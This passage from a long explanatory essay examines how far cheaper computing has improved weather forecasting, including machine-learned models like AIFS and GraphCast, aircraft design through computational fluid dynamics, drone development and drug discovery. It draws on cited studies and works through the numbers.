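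The oil result rests on a single company, BP. The researchers had planned to study four, but ExxonMobil and Total had too few data points, and they dropped Chevron because its success rate kept jumping between 0 and 100 percent from one year to the next. The BP estimate is also hard to take literally. BP's computing power grew 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, so at 43 points per tenfold increase, its success rate should have risen by about 230 percentage points, which is impossible. The estimate can fit the data only because the study also finds that, with computing held constant, the success rate would have fallen by 14 points a year, or about 290 points over the period. These two huge effects nearly cancel, and because BP's computing power grew so steadily over time, a small error in one would produce a large error in the other. There is good evidence that better seismic maps help drillers,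 but not that a tenfold increase in computing power adds 43 points to their success rate.

The effect of computing on weather forecasts is also hard to isolate, because computing power grew so steadily over time. At NOAA, the calendar year alone accounts for 98 percent of the variation in the logarithm of computing power. Anything else that improved year after year, such as satellites, weather stations or the modellers' understanding of clouds, would therefore look like an effect of computing. The high R² in the table can't rule this out, because two series that both rise over time will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated.

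A common remedy is to compare changes instead of levels, by checking whether performance rose more when computing rose more. Thompson and colleagues did this in an appendix.

| Job | Gain from ten times the computing, using levels | Using changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 242 points | 93 points (weak evidence) |
| Go | 246 points | 209 points |
| Weather, 3 days ahead | 0.33°F | 0.21°F |
| Weather, 4 days ahead | 0.35°F | 0.09°F (could be zero) |
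| Weather, 5 days ahead | 0.33°F | 0.10°F (could be zero) |
| Weather, 6 days ahead | 0.36°F | 0.06°F (could be zero) |
| Weather, 7 days ahead | 0.30°F | 0.17°F (could be zero) |
| Protein shapes | 6.7 points | 7.5 points (four observations) |
| Oil (BP) | 43 percentage points | 22 percentage points |

When the regressions use changes instead of levels, most of the estimates shrink, some by a lot. Among the weather results, only the three-day one clearly holds up. (Oddly, the chess regression on changes lists 82 observations, while the one on levels lists 31.) Thompson and colleagues point out that this test is harsh because it counts only immediate gains, and programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine. That delay probably explains part of the drop.

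Their main defence of a causal reading rests on how NOAA buys computers, not on statistics. Before buying one, NOAA's staff let a forecasting model run for, say, two hours instead of one and check whether the forecast improves. If it does, they apply for a machine fast enough to do the same work in one hour. Owners of such machines have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them, which would be strange if the extra computing didn't help. In MIT News' *Q&A* about the study, Thompson added that NOAA's computing grew in large jumps, and that performance "really jumps" when a new machine arrives.

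This is convincing evidence that more computing improves forecasts, but much weaker evidence of how much, because new machines usually come with new software. Thompson told MIT News that users "must constantly redesign their algorithms" to exploit 10 or 100 times the power. The paper's conclusion credits computing power together with the algorithm changes needed to use it.

Tests that change only the program or only the computer give some idea of how much each contributes. Thompson and colleagues cite one in which a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 processor would have reached Kasparov's level. Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to do that a few years later. Old programs also play much better on new machines, so both the program and the computer clearly matter in chess.

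The group behind Rosetta@home, a project that uses the idle time of volunteers' computers, ran the same protein-prediction program with increasing amounts of computing. Ten times as much raised its score by 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100. (The paper's text gives this as 3 to 8 percent, but the coefficients in its table are on a scale from 0 to 1.) For the hardest proteins, the kind in the main analysis, the gain was 0.3 points, roughly a twentieth of the 6.7 points in the main result. More computing would have improved the old method very little, so the jump in protein prediction came mostly from new methods that could use large amounts of computing.

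The figure for each field is best understood as the combined effect of ten times more computing and the software people wrote for it. The effect of the computing alone was smaller.

### Has machine learning broken the relation?

Since 2022, weather forecasters have had AI models that need far less computing per forecast. Developers train such a model by showing it the state of the atmosphere at one moment, having it predict the state six hours later, and adjusting it repeatedly until its errors are small. The model contains no equations for air or heat. To forecast ten days ahead, it predicts six hours ahead forty times, using each prediction as the starting point for the next.

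ECMWF has run its own version, AIFS, alongside its physics-based model since February 2025. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) reports that training took about three days on a supercomputer. Once trained, AIFS produces a ten-day forecast in two and a half minutes on a single GPU. In tests on the weather of 2023, its forecasts were as accurate as those the physics-based model made 12 to 24 hours closer to the event.

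In July 2025 ECMWF added an AI ensemble of 51 forecasts, which runs more than ten times faster than the physics-based ensemble and uses about a thousandth of the energy (ECMWF, 2025). NOAA followed in December with a model retrained from Google DeepMind's GraphCast. According to NOAA figures in WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), a 16-day forecast from this model uses 0.3 percent of the computing that the physics-based model needs, a saving of two and a half tenfold steps. NOAA's AI ensemble uses 9 percent.

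These savings don't count the energy used for training, as a NOAA scientist acknowledged to TechSpot. But training doesn't have to use much energy. In *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026) estimate that GraphCast took about four weeks to train on 32 AI chips. They matched its accuracy with a simpler design that trained in about six hours on 32 GPUs and needed roughly a seventeenth of the operations. An agency that runs several forecasts a day would quickly save more energy than that training used.

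The AI forecasts are moderately better. *Forecast performance 2025*, Haiden and Chevallier's review for ECMWF, puts the reduction in error at typically 5 to 15 percent for forecasts several days ahead. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) finds a similar gain of about 10 percent for wave heights, and ECMWF (2026) put AI wave forecasts into service in May. NOAA's temperature forecasts got worse by roughly half a degree for each extra day ahead, and on the old trend it took about nine years of growth in computing to gain a day. By that rough measure, AI gave forecasters four to nine years' worth of ordinary progress, at a small fraction of the running cost.

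AI models still do worse than physics-based models in some important cases. At both ECMWF and NOAA, they predict the paths of tropical cyclones better but underestimate how strong the storms will be. AIFS also predicts too little heavy rain. Moldovan and colleagues attribute this partly to its coarser grid and partly to its training, which penalises large errors so heavily that the model scores best by predicting values closer to the average. ECMWF trains its AI ensemble differently to avoid this smoothing, but *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) shows that it still underestimated the rainfall by more than the physics-based ensemble when a storm dropped up to 446 mm on the southern Alps in a day. AIFS can predict some rare events well, though. It forecast a record snowstorm on the US Gulf Coast ten days ahead, earlier than the physics-based model, although its training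 data contained nothing quite like it.

Some of the AI models' advantage also disappears once forecasters correct known biases in the physics-based forecasts. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared the two ECMWF ensembles' wind forecasts at more than 9,000 weather stations. Statistically correcting both made the differences much smaller, and the clearest remaining ones were at short range, where the physics-based model was better. NOAA gets its best results by combining 31 AI forecasts with 31 physics-based ones. More computing still improves physics-based models. According to Haiden and Chevallier, a version of ECMWF's model with a 4.4 km grid scores higher than the standard 9 km one.

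### The new limit is data

For AI weather models, the relevant computing is the amount used in training rather than in each forecast. In *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained five designs under the same conditions. The models' errors followed a power law in the amount of data processed, which for a given model is proportional to the computing used. Ten times as much computing cut the squared error by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2, depending on the design. This is equivalent to cutting the ordinary error by 32 to 44 percent, compared with about 8 percent per tenfold increase for NOAA's three-day forecasts.

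The comparison favors AI because Yu and colleagues measured errors only six hours ahead, and the models were still learning what physics-based models have built in from the start, a stage when improvement is faster. Subramanian and colleagues found signs that the steep gains don't continue once a model is already good. They trained models with computing budgets spanning a factor of a thousand, and accuracy improved predictably throughout. They then extended the trend to budgets 5 and 37.5 times larger still and trained a model at each. Both models were less accurate than predicted.

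The most likely reason is that the models ran out of new training data. Nearly all of them train on ERA5, ECMWF's hour-by-hour reconstruction of past weather, which contains about 350,000 snapshots of the global atmosphere from 1979 to 2022. The largest model in the study went through its training data about 14 times and began to memorise it. Measures to prevent this helped somewhat but did not restore the trend. Consistent with this explanation, Moldovan and colleagues found that, except for rain, most of the improvement in their new version of AIFS came from more training data and more recent data.

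AI forecasts can use so little computing partly because they also depend on a great deal of earlier work. To make ERA5, ECMWF used its physics-based model to combine decades of readings from satellites, balloons, ships and weather stations into a consistent history. ECMWF's operational AI models also start each forecast from a physics-based system's estimate of the current weather. The AI models replace the most repetitive part of the calculation and rely on the older system for the rest.

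ECMWF is trying to remove part of that dependence. Its *From observations to forecasts* (November 2026) describes an experimental system that now makes real-time forecasts directly from observations, without the physics-based estimate of current conditions. ECMWF is also producing ERA6, a successor to ERA5 that will cover more than 75 years, and expects the first part in late 2027 (*ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, 2026). Better reconstructions can extract more information from old measurements, but extra computing cannot supply measurements that nobody took.

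## What has cheap computing changed in aircraft?

Computers now do much of the work of shaping an aircraft's wing. But while a weather agency can simply publish what its computers calculate, an aircraft maker still has to build the wing, prove that it is safe, and sell the aircraft to airlines that watch their fuel bills. Airliners are far safer than in the early 1970s and burn about 40 percent less fuel for the same load, but they fly no faster and take much longer to develop.

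### Calculating the air around a wing

Engineers used to test a wing design by measuring the forces on a scale model in a wind tunnel. Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) means calculating the flow of air or liquid on a computer instead. The equations date from the first half of the nineteenth century and apply Newton's laws to a fluid. Air that enters a small region must either leave it or become denser there, and air speeds up or slows down when pressure or friction acts on it.

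Nobody can solve these equations exactly for an aircraft, so engineers use a grid of small cells, as weather forecasters do. The computer looks for values of pressure, speed and temperature in each cell that agree with those in the neighbouring cells. For a steady flow, it corrects the values over and over until they stop changing.

Simulating the airflow over a wing takes a lot of computing because of turbulence. Friction slows the air next to the wing, creating a thin boundary layer in which eddies form. The largest eddies are about as big as the layer is thick, and the smallest measure a tiny fraction of a millimetre. They affect the drag and determine whether the air follows the wing or breaks away from it. Engineers can choose how many of the eddies to calculate.

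| Method | What the computer calculates | What a formula estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reynolds-averaged (RANS) | the average flow | the effect of all the eddies |
| Wall-modelled large-eddy simulation | the larger eddies | the smallest eddies and those closest to the surface |
| Direct numerical simulation | every eddy | nothing |

The formulas in the last column are called turbulence models. They work well for flows similar to the ones engineers used to tune them, and less well for others.

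In *On the role and challenges of CFD in the aerospace industry*, Spalart and Venkatakrishnan (2016) calculate how much computing the middle option would need for a whole wing. They fill the boundary layer with cubes as tall as the layer's thickness, δ. Each unit of wing area needs 1/δ² cubes, so a layer half as thick needs four times as many. A wing needs about 4 million cubes. With 32 grid points along each edge, a cube contains 32,768 points, so the wing needs about 130 billion. The computer must update all of them millions of times because the eddies keep changing.

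Suppose each update of a point takes 3,000 operations and the simulation needs 3 million steps, for a total of about 10²¹ operations. A supercomputer rated at 10¹⁸ operations per second, but running at 3 percent of that on this kind of problem, would take about 11 hours. Extending the flaps roughly triples the number of points, and simulating 300 combinations of speed, angle and flap setting would then take more than a year. Thirty-two points along the edge of a cube is also a bare minimum. One research simulation of a shock wave hitting a boundary layer used about 30 times as many points per cube.

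Calculating every eddy around an aircraft is far beyond today's computers. By 2010 researchers could do it for a golf ball that wasn't spinning, using a billion points, but not for a tennis ball, because of its fuzz. In 2000 Spalart predicted that computers would manage a whole aircraft around 2080, but by 2016 he was no longer confident it would happen this century. The paper says it would take about 20 more orders of magnitude of computing power, which it equates with doubling every two years until 2080. That doubling would supply only about ten, so one of the two figures must be wrong. Even the smaller increase would be hard to achieve now that chips are improving more slowly.

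### From 77 wings to 11

Boeing's engineers found CFD very useful long before they could calculate eddies. In 1973 they ran between 100 and 200 computer simulations of the flow around aircraft, according to a history of CFD at Boeing by Johnson, Tinoco and Yu (2005). In 2002 they ran more than 20,000, on far more complicated shapes. Over the same period, the power and affordability of their computers improved by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

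Boeing tested far fewer wings in wind tunnels for the 787 than for the 767 of the early 1980s. *Contributions of CFD to the 787* (Ball, 2008), a set of slides by one of the company's chief engineers, gives 77 wings for the 767 and 11 for the 787. In a 2003 press release, Boeing put the 767's total at "more than 50 different wing configurations" and predicted no more than a dozen for the new aircraft. The two figures for the 767 are compatible, though Boeing may have counted small variations as separate wings in only one of them. The number of wings tested fell sevenfold according to the slides, and at least fourfold according to the press release's figures.

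Testing wing designs on a computer saves a lot of time, because a wind tunnel model takes nearly four months to build and even a slight change of twist requires a new wing. On a computer, a designer can change the twist by changing a number. Better mathematics also helped. To find out how drag depends on 200 features of a wing's shape, an engineer could change each one slightly and run the program 200 more times. The adjoint method gets all 200 answers from one extra calculation of similar size.

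Boeing used this freedom to make better wings as well as to test fewer of them. According to Ball, one of its later wings was 21 percent thicker than those of the 757 and 767 and still flew faster. A thicker wing can be lighter for the same strength, and it holds more fuel. CFD also helped designers fit large engines close under the wing of the 737, where they disturb the airflow around the wing.

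Much of this success came from calculations that need relatively little computing power. At cruise, the boundary layer is thin and the air outside it flows almost without friction or swirl. One of Boeing's main design programs therefore solves simplified equations for the outer air and adds a separate estimate for the boundary layer. Engineers now trust the results enough to design the wing for cruise by computer and use a wind tunnel to confirm the design. They still want to measure drag, because a 1 percent difference matters to an airline and the calculations aren't reliably that accurate.

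The rest of the development process changed much less, as Johnson, Tinoco and Yu acknowledged. When Spalart and Venkatakrishnan wrote, a new wing still needed about a year of round-the-clock tunnel time. Engineers used it to test flaps, control surfaces, ice, noise, failures and the loads on every part of the aircraft. Once a model is in the tunnel, each additional measurement costs little, while each additional CFD run costs about as much as the last, so the tunnel becomes cheaper when engineers need to test hundreds of conditions. Rich Wahls of NASA told a conference in 2025 that computation had reduced the number of models engineers need but was "not mature enough to eliminate the need for wind tunnels", according to Aerospace America's *Collaboration Key to Advancing High-Confidence Design Analysis Tools for Safe, Efficient Aircraft* (2025).

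### The edges of flight

Simulations are least reliable where a mistake is most dangerous. When an aircraft slows down to land, the pilot raises the nose and extends the flaps to keep up enough lift. Beyond a certain angle the air breaks away from the wing and lift falls, which is a stall. The lift *L* is

L = ½ × ρ × V² × S × C,

where ρ is the density of the air, V the speed, S the wing area, and C the lift coefficient, which depends on the wing's shape and angle. The highest value that C can reach sets the lowest speed at which the aircraft can fly. If the true maximum is 5 percent below the predicted one, an airliner designed to land at 200 tonnes has to leave 10 tonnes behind to land at the same speed. That is about a hundred passengers with their luggage.

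For years NASA has funded research aimed at predicting an aircraft's maximum lift to within 5 percent. *The State of Scale-Resolving Simulations for Aircraft High-Lift Applications* (Coleman, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists at a NASA workshop in May 2025 agreed that large-eddy simulation had become much better at predicting the maximum lift of a realistic airliner model. Aerospace America also reported progress, including a simulation of that model near maximum lift, run on Frontier, one of the world's fastest supercomputers.

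Many problems remained, though. The simulations were still poor at predicting where air would separate from the flaps, and at lower angles they often did worse than the averaged methods, which need less computing. Nobody had yet shown that the simulations could predict a different aircraft's maximum lift before anyone had measured it. The specialists had worked for years on one public test shape whose measured lift they knew, so some of their success may come from learning what works for that shape.

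Whether more computing would solve these problems depends partly on what counts as solving them. Spalart and Venkatakrishnan accept that a powerful enough computer could calculate every eddy and do without turbulence models. Their categorical claim that even unlimited computing power would not make CFD a solved problem is therefore too strong for turbulence, if taken literally. But some of the problems have other causes. Engineers don't know the exact shape of a wing as it bends in flight, or how rough its surface will be after years of service. Users also make mistakes, such as one who ran a two-dimensional program on the silhouette of an aircraft.

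The equations, once simplified for the computer, can also have several solutions. For one wing with its flaps out, the same program on the same grid gave different amounts of lift at the same angle, depending on its starting values. Real air can behave similarly, but only over a much narrower range of angles than in the calculations. Finer grids seem to remove some of the extra solutions, although the researchers hadn't searched those grids as thoroughly. Someone still has to measure the lift to find out which solution is right.

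An airliner needs a great deal of validation, which means finding out by experiment, trial or proof whether a prediction or design is right. Before it can carry passengers, a regulator such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design, based largely on ground and flight tests. Certification by analysis would replace some of those tests with calculations, as manufacturers already do for some small changes to existing aircraft. In slides from 2008, Ball described certification by simulation as "tomorrow" and asked when tomorrow would come. Seventeen years later, some participants at the NASA workshop still thought it very far off, because flight tests continue to surprise aerodynamicists. A 2021 study for NASA set a target of 2040.

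The boom in AI computing may help computational fluid dynamics (CFD) less than one would expect. According to Coleman and colleagues, chipmakers now design their fastest processors for AI, which needs far less numerical precision than CFD normally uses. The specialists warned that future chips may handle high-precision arithmetic poorly, and that programmers may have to rewrite their flow programs to use lower precision.

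### Why airliners fly no faster

Airliners stopped getting faster in 1958, before computational fluid dynamics (CFD) existed, so a lack of computing can't be the reason. Air speeds up as it passes over the top of a wing. When an airliner flies at about Mach 0.85, or 85 percent of the speed of sound, some of that air is already moving faster than sound. It then slows abruptly in a shock wave, which wastes energy and can make the boundary layer separate. Drag rises steeply with any further increase in speed. Swept wings and specially shaped upper surfaces delay this rise, and CFD is very useful for designing them, but it gains only a few hundredths of a Mach number.

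Concorde showed the drawbacks of flying faster than sound. At twice the speed of sound, it produced about 7 units of lift for each unit of drag, compared with about 17 for a Boeing 747 at cruising speed. It burned roughly three times as much fuel per seat as the 747. Its shock waves also reached the ground as a sonic boom, and the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, which left mainly ocean routes. Airlines bought only 14 Concordes, and the last one retired in 2003.

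Noise limits around airports push in the same direction. A jet engine produces thrust by throwing air backwards, and the share of its mechanical power that moves the aircraft is

2 / (1 + v_jet / v_aircraft).

At 250 metres per second, an engine with a 500 m/s jet turns 67 percent of the power it adds to the air into useful propulsion, compared with 83 percent for a 350 m/s jet. The slower jet is also much quieter, but the engine needs a big fan to move enough air for the same thrust. Supersonic aircraft need slim engines with fast jets for cruise, which makes them noisy at takeoff.

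In 2001 Boeing offered airlines a faster plane, the Sonic Cruiser, which would have flown at up to Mach 0.98, about 15 percent faster than existing airliners. Airlines preferred lower costs, so Boeing dropped the project in 2002 and put some of its technology into the aircraft that became the 787, which cruises at Mach 0.85. Boeing had far better computers for designing aircraft than it had in 1958, and its customers wanted it to use them to save fuel.

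Computing may help remove one obstacle to supersonic flight, the sonic boom. Engineers used CFD to design a long, thin shape for NASA's X-59, which first flew in October 2025. The shape is meant to keep shock waves from merging, so that people on the ground should hear a soft thump instead of a boom. In June 2025, the US president ordered the FAA to repeal its ban on supersonic flight over land. Flights over towns are still needed to find out whether residents will accept the thump, and a quieter shape doesn't remove the fuel penalty of supersonic flight.

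### One percent less fuel a year

The average new jet in 2019 burned 41 percent less fuel for a given load and distance than the average new jet in 1970, according to the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. That is a fall of about 1 percent a year. Between 1973 and 2002, the number of computer simulations of airflow run at Boeing rose by about 18 percent a year.

Computing accounts for only part of the fuel saving. Boeing said the 787 would use 20 percent less fuel than the aircraft it competed with. Ball attributes the 787's performance to its aerodynamics, new engines, electrical systems and lighter structure, half of it made of composites such as carbon fibre. Computers played a part in each, even in planning how machines lay the carbon-fibre tape. Nobody has measured how much fuel the 787 would burn if Boeing had designed it with the computers of 1980. The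 slow rate of saving doesn't show that computing hardly mattered, because the early jets left more room for improvement, and without better tools the saving might have slowed to well below 1 percent a year.

### Computers in the cockpit

Flying became much safer over the same period. In 2024 Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated that one airline passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Safety therefore improved roughly fortyfold, much more than fuel burn did.

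Onboard computers are part of the reason the death rate has fallen. A terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map and alerts the crew before they fly into a hillside. When two aircraft get too close, their collision-avoidance computers direct one crew to climb and the other to descend. Pilots also practise engine failures in simulators that depend on computers. More reliable engines, better training and decades of accident investigations helped too, and we can't tell from the fall in the death rate how much each contributed.

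In many newer airliners, the pilot's controls send signals to a computer, which moves the control surfaces and can block a command that would stall the aircraft. Some aircraft also adjust their control surfaces automatically in a gust or sharp manoeuvre to reduce the force bending the wing, so designers can make the wing lighter by using less metal at its root. Spalart and Venkatakrishnan describe another system that keeps the tail from striking the runway. Such systems make an aircraft harder to simulate, because the air moves the wing, the computer reacts, and the reaction changes the airflow.

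Software can also cause new kinds of crashes. The Boeing 737 MAX's engines are larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, which affects how the aircraft handles at steep angles. Boeing added software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the angle was too steep. In 2018 and 2019, false sensor readings on two flights made the software push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months and has examined Boeing's designs more strictly since.

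### Longer to develop

Fewer wing tests have not shortened the wait for a new airliner.

| Boeing aircraft | Programme launch | First passenger service | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 747 | 1966 | 1970 | 4 |
| 767 | 1978 | 1982 | 4 |
| 777 | 1990 | 1995 | 5 |
| 787 | 2004 | 2011 | 7½ |
| 777X | 2013 | 2027 at the earliest | at least 13 |

The 787's longest delays came mainly from manufacturing and structural problems rather than aerodynamics. Boeing had suppliers build much of the plane, and some of them delivered unfinished sections. In 2009 a test also showed that the joint between wing and body was weaker than Boeing's computer models had predicted, and the company had to reinforce it before the first flight.

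The 777X is a version of an existing aircraft, with a new carbon-fibre wing and new engines. It first flew in January 2020, and by July 2026 it was seven years behind its original schedule (Wicho, 2026, *Emirates dice que no está dispuesta a aceptar ninguno de los primeros*). One problem is that a seal joining the front and rear sections of the engine wore out in tests sooner than its manufacturer, GE Aerospace, had expected (KSL, September 2026, *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X*). GE redesigned the seal and began shipping engines with the new version, which the FAA still had to certify.

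The 777X's schedule has kept slipping. In July 2026 the airline Emirates expected its first 777X in the second quarter of 2027 (Reuters, *Emirates boss uses Farnborough to air industry frustration over delivery delays*, 2026). It now expects the first one only at the end of that year (airliners.de, a German trade site, *Emirates erwartet erste 777X erst Ende 2027 und entscheidet bald über 787*). In November its president still hoped for up to five during 2027 (Reuters, *Emirates hopes to get up to five Boeing 777X jets next year*, 2026). Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* described certification as heading for another delay. Boeing lost $4.8 billion on its operations in the third quarter of 2025, when it took a $4.9 billion charge on the 777X.

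Regulation explains some of the lost time. Boeing announced in October 2026 that the FAA had certified the 737-7, the smallest member of the MAX family, in the third quarter. It had first flown in 2018, and airlines had been flying a larger MAX for years. Better simulation of the air around the wing couldn't have saved much of that time, or shown how long an engine seal would last. Faster computers shorten a project only if calculations are holding it up, and these projects were mostly held up by waits for parts, tests and approvals.

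### Small drones

Cheap chips made a new kind of small drone practical. The usual design, the quadcopter, has four propellers driven by electric motors. To fly forward, it speeds up the rear pair and slows the front pair, which tips the body so that some of the thrust points backwards. To turn left or right, it speeds up the two propellers that spin in one direction and slows the other two.

In 1907 the Breguet brothers and Charles Richet built a four-rotor machine in France that lifted a man off the ground, but four helpers had to hold it steady. A quadcopter tips over within moments unless something keeps correcting it, and a pilot can't adjust four motors fast enough, so a chip does it. Hundreds of times a second, the chip reads how fast the body is turning, compares this with what the pilot asked for, and changes the speed of each motor to reduce the difference.

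Smartphone makers created much of the market for tiny motion sensors and low-power processors, and mass production brought their prices down to a few dollars. A conventional helicopter steers by changing the angle of its blades during every turn of the rotor, which requires an intricate mechanism of rods and bearings. A quadcopter replaces that mechanism with software. By 2013 a hobbyist could buy a ready-to-fly quadcopter for under $700. Ukraine has since built millions of small attack drones, many for a few hundred dollars each.

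Developers can also improve a drone much faster than an airliner. If a new control program fails, they lose a cheap machine with nobody on board, and they can try again the same day. For a small drone, trial and error is often cheaper than an accurate simulation. In the United States, drones under 25 kg can generally fly commercially without the airworthiness certificate that an airliner needs.

The advantage shrinks as the drone gets bigger. The least power that can keep a machine of mass *m* hovering is

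P = √((m × g)³ / (2 × ρ × A)),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, ρ the density of the air and A the area that the propellers sweep. A 1 kg drone with four 24 cm propellers needs at least 46 watts, and perhaps twice that in practice, so a 60 watt-hour battery keeps it up for about 40 minutes. If every dimension grows tenfold, the mass grows a thousandfold but the propeller area only a hundredfold. Each kilogram then takes about three times as much power to lift, and the flight lasts about 12 minutes. A faster chip would barely lengthen it, because the motors use nearly all the energy.

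## Why has cheap computing not made new medicines cheaper to develop?

Nobody has equations for how a patient will respond to a new drug, whereas aircraft designers know the equations that govern air, even where they can't solve them. Companies find out what a drug does in patients by giving it to people, and almost nine out of ten drugs that get that far fail. Scannell and Bosley (2016) report in *When Quality Beats Quantity* that the cost of developing a new drug, after inflation, rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010.

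### From target to approval

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein in the body and changing what it does. A project usually starts with a target, a protein that researchers suspect of causing or worsening a disease. They test large numbers of compounds until they find a hit, a compound that attaches to the target. Chemists then make many variants of the hit, looking for one that also survives in the bloodstream and does not affect other proteins. Researchers test the best variant in animals for toxic effects.

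Clinical trials, which test a treatment in people, usually have three phases. Phase 1 gives the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy ones, to find a safe dose. Phase 2 gives it to perhaps one or two hundred patients to see whether it seems to help. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. A regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, then decides whether to approve the drug.

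In 2010, Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated the time, cost and success rate of each stage of drug development. A company needs several attempts at each stage for every drug that reaches patients.

| Stage | Years | Cost of one attempt | Share that succeed | Attempts per approved drug | Cost per approved drug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding a hit | 1 | $1m | 80% | 24.3 | $24m |
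| Turning it into a promising compound | 1.5 | $2.5m | 75% | 19.4 | $49m |
| Improving the compound | 2 | $10m | 85% | 14.6 | $146m |
| Animal tests | 1 | $5m | 69% | 12.4 | $62m |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 | $15m | 54% | 8.6 | $128m |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 | $40m | 34% | 4.6 | $185m |
| Phase 3 | 2.5 | $150m | 70% | 1.6 | $235m |
| Regulator's review | 1.5 | $40m | 91% | 1.1 | $44m |

The stages add up to 13.5 years and $873 million. Companies also wait years for any return, so Paul and colleagues charged 11 percent a year for the money tied up, which brought the total to $1.78 billion. The estimates are old, but the pattern still holds. Most drugs fail in Phase 2, usually because they don't help patients enough.

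Computers help most with the first three stages. These make up 38 percent of the $1.78 billion cost of a new drug, a large share because companies pay for them long before they sell anything. If a computer did all three for free, a new drug would still cost about $1.1 billion. Raising the phase 2 success rate from 34 to 50 percent would cut the cost to about $1.3 billion without making any stage cheaper, because companies would need fewer attempts at phase 2 and the stages before it.

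### Eroom's law

Jack Scannell and three co-authors calculated in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012) that the number of new drugs the FDA approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of industry research spending halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010. Over sixty years, that is a roughly hundredfold fall. They called the trend Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. By 2010 the average new drug took $2.17 billion of research spending, according to Soft Machines' *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*. The essay extends the trend, for fun, to 2329, when a single drug would cost more than the world's output.

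Meanwhile, the research tools improved. By the end of the 1990s a chemist could make perhaps 800 times as many compounds a year as two decades earlier. The cost of testing a collection of compounds against a protein fell tenfold from the mid-1990s, and DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster than in the 1970s. Scannell notes in an essay for the OECD that sequencing improved even faster than computer chips.

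In their 2012 paper, Scannell and his co-authors give several reasons. New drugs have to beat the good ones already on the market, many of them now cheap generics. They compare this to writing pop songs that must be better than the Beatles' when everyone can have the Beatles' records for free. Regulators also tighten their rules after each scandal and seldom loosen them. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects, the US Congress required companies to prove that their drugs work, not only that they are safe. Companies also spent heavily on research when profits were high, adding staff and projects that contributed little.

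The last cause is too much faith in laboratory biology and mass screening. Researchers in the 1950s often tried a compound on animals or patients early to see what happened. By the 1990s they more often picked one protein, screened hundreds of thousands of compounds against it, and assumed that a compound that acted on the protein would help the patient. Computing made this approach easier, but it can't have caused the whole decline, which began before drug companies had much computing power.

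The measure is crude. It gives a cure for hepatitis C the same weight as a drug that adds a few weeks to a cancer patient's life, and it compares each year's approvals with that year's spending, most of which pays for later approvals. But neither problem could plausibly account for a hundredfold fall in the measure.

The decline in approvals per dollar stopped around 2010. The FDA approved 21 new drugs that year and 50 in 2024. Spending rose too, but Ringel, Scannell and colleagues concluded in *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020) that approvals per dollar had started to recover. In *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, Teslo (2026) attributes the change partly to genetics, which has helped companies pick better targets. Companies also moved into cancer and rare diseases, where regulators often ask for less evidence because patients have few alternatives. This move raises the number of approvals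 without making it easier to develop drugs for other conditions, such as heart disease. Even a doubling of approvals per dollar would reverse only one of nearly seven halvings.

### A better test or a bigger search

Scannell and Bosley argue that results got worse even as tools improved so much because the tools made companies faster at using tests that don't predict very well what happens in patients. They call a test's ability to predict this its predictive validity, and they measure it as the correlation, ρ, between a compound's score on the test and how well it would do in people. A test with a ρ of 1 ranks compounds perfectly, while one with a ρ of 0 is no better than picking at random.

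Suppose that 1 compound in 100 would make a good drug, and that a company tests 10,000 compounds for each one it takes forward. Scannell and Bosley assume that test scores and true quality both follow bell curves, which we can measure in standard deviations from the average. The top ten-thousandth of compounds have an average test score of about 3.96. Their average true quality is only ρ × 3.96, where ρ is the correlation between test scores and true quality, because some of what raises a compound's score has nothing to do with patients. If ρ is 0.4, their average true quality is 1.58, but a good drug needs at least 2.33, the level that 1 compound in 100 reaches. True quality varies around 1.58 with a standard deviation of about 0.92, so the chosen compound has a 21 percent chance of being good enough.

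The same calculation for other tests and other numbers of compounds gives these odds.

| Compounds tested for each one chosen | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 2.6% | 21% | 35% |
| 100,000 | 3.0% | 28% | 46% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.3% | 35% | 57% |

Raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.5 helps as much as testing a hundred times as many compounds. With the poor test in the first column, testing a hundred times as many compounds makes almost no difference.

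Most people in the industry would notice a machine that tests ten times as many compounds. They usually couldn't distinguish a change of 0.1 in a correlation from experimental noise, if they could measure it at all. Scannell and Bosley suspect that managers therefore invested in faster testing, which is easy to measure and report.

Several mediocre tests are a poor substitute for a good one. In one of the paper's examples, a tenth of all compounds are good, and each test on its own would pass a tenth of all compounds. A single test with a correlation (ρ) of 0.9 with results in patients finds one good compound for every 14 it examines. Three tests in a row, each correlated at 0.6 with the others and with results in patients, find one for every 70, and a larger share of the compounds they pass are bad. A second test can even make the selection worse if it correlates closely with the first but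 poorly with results in patients. Laboratories risk this when they judge a new test by comparing it with an old one.

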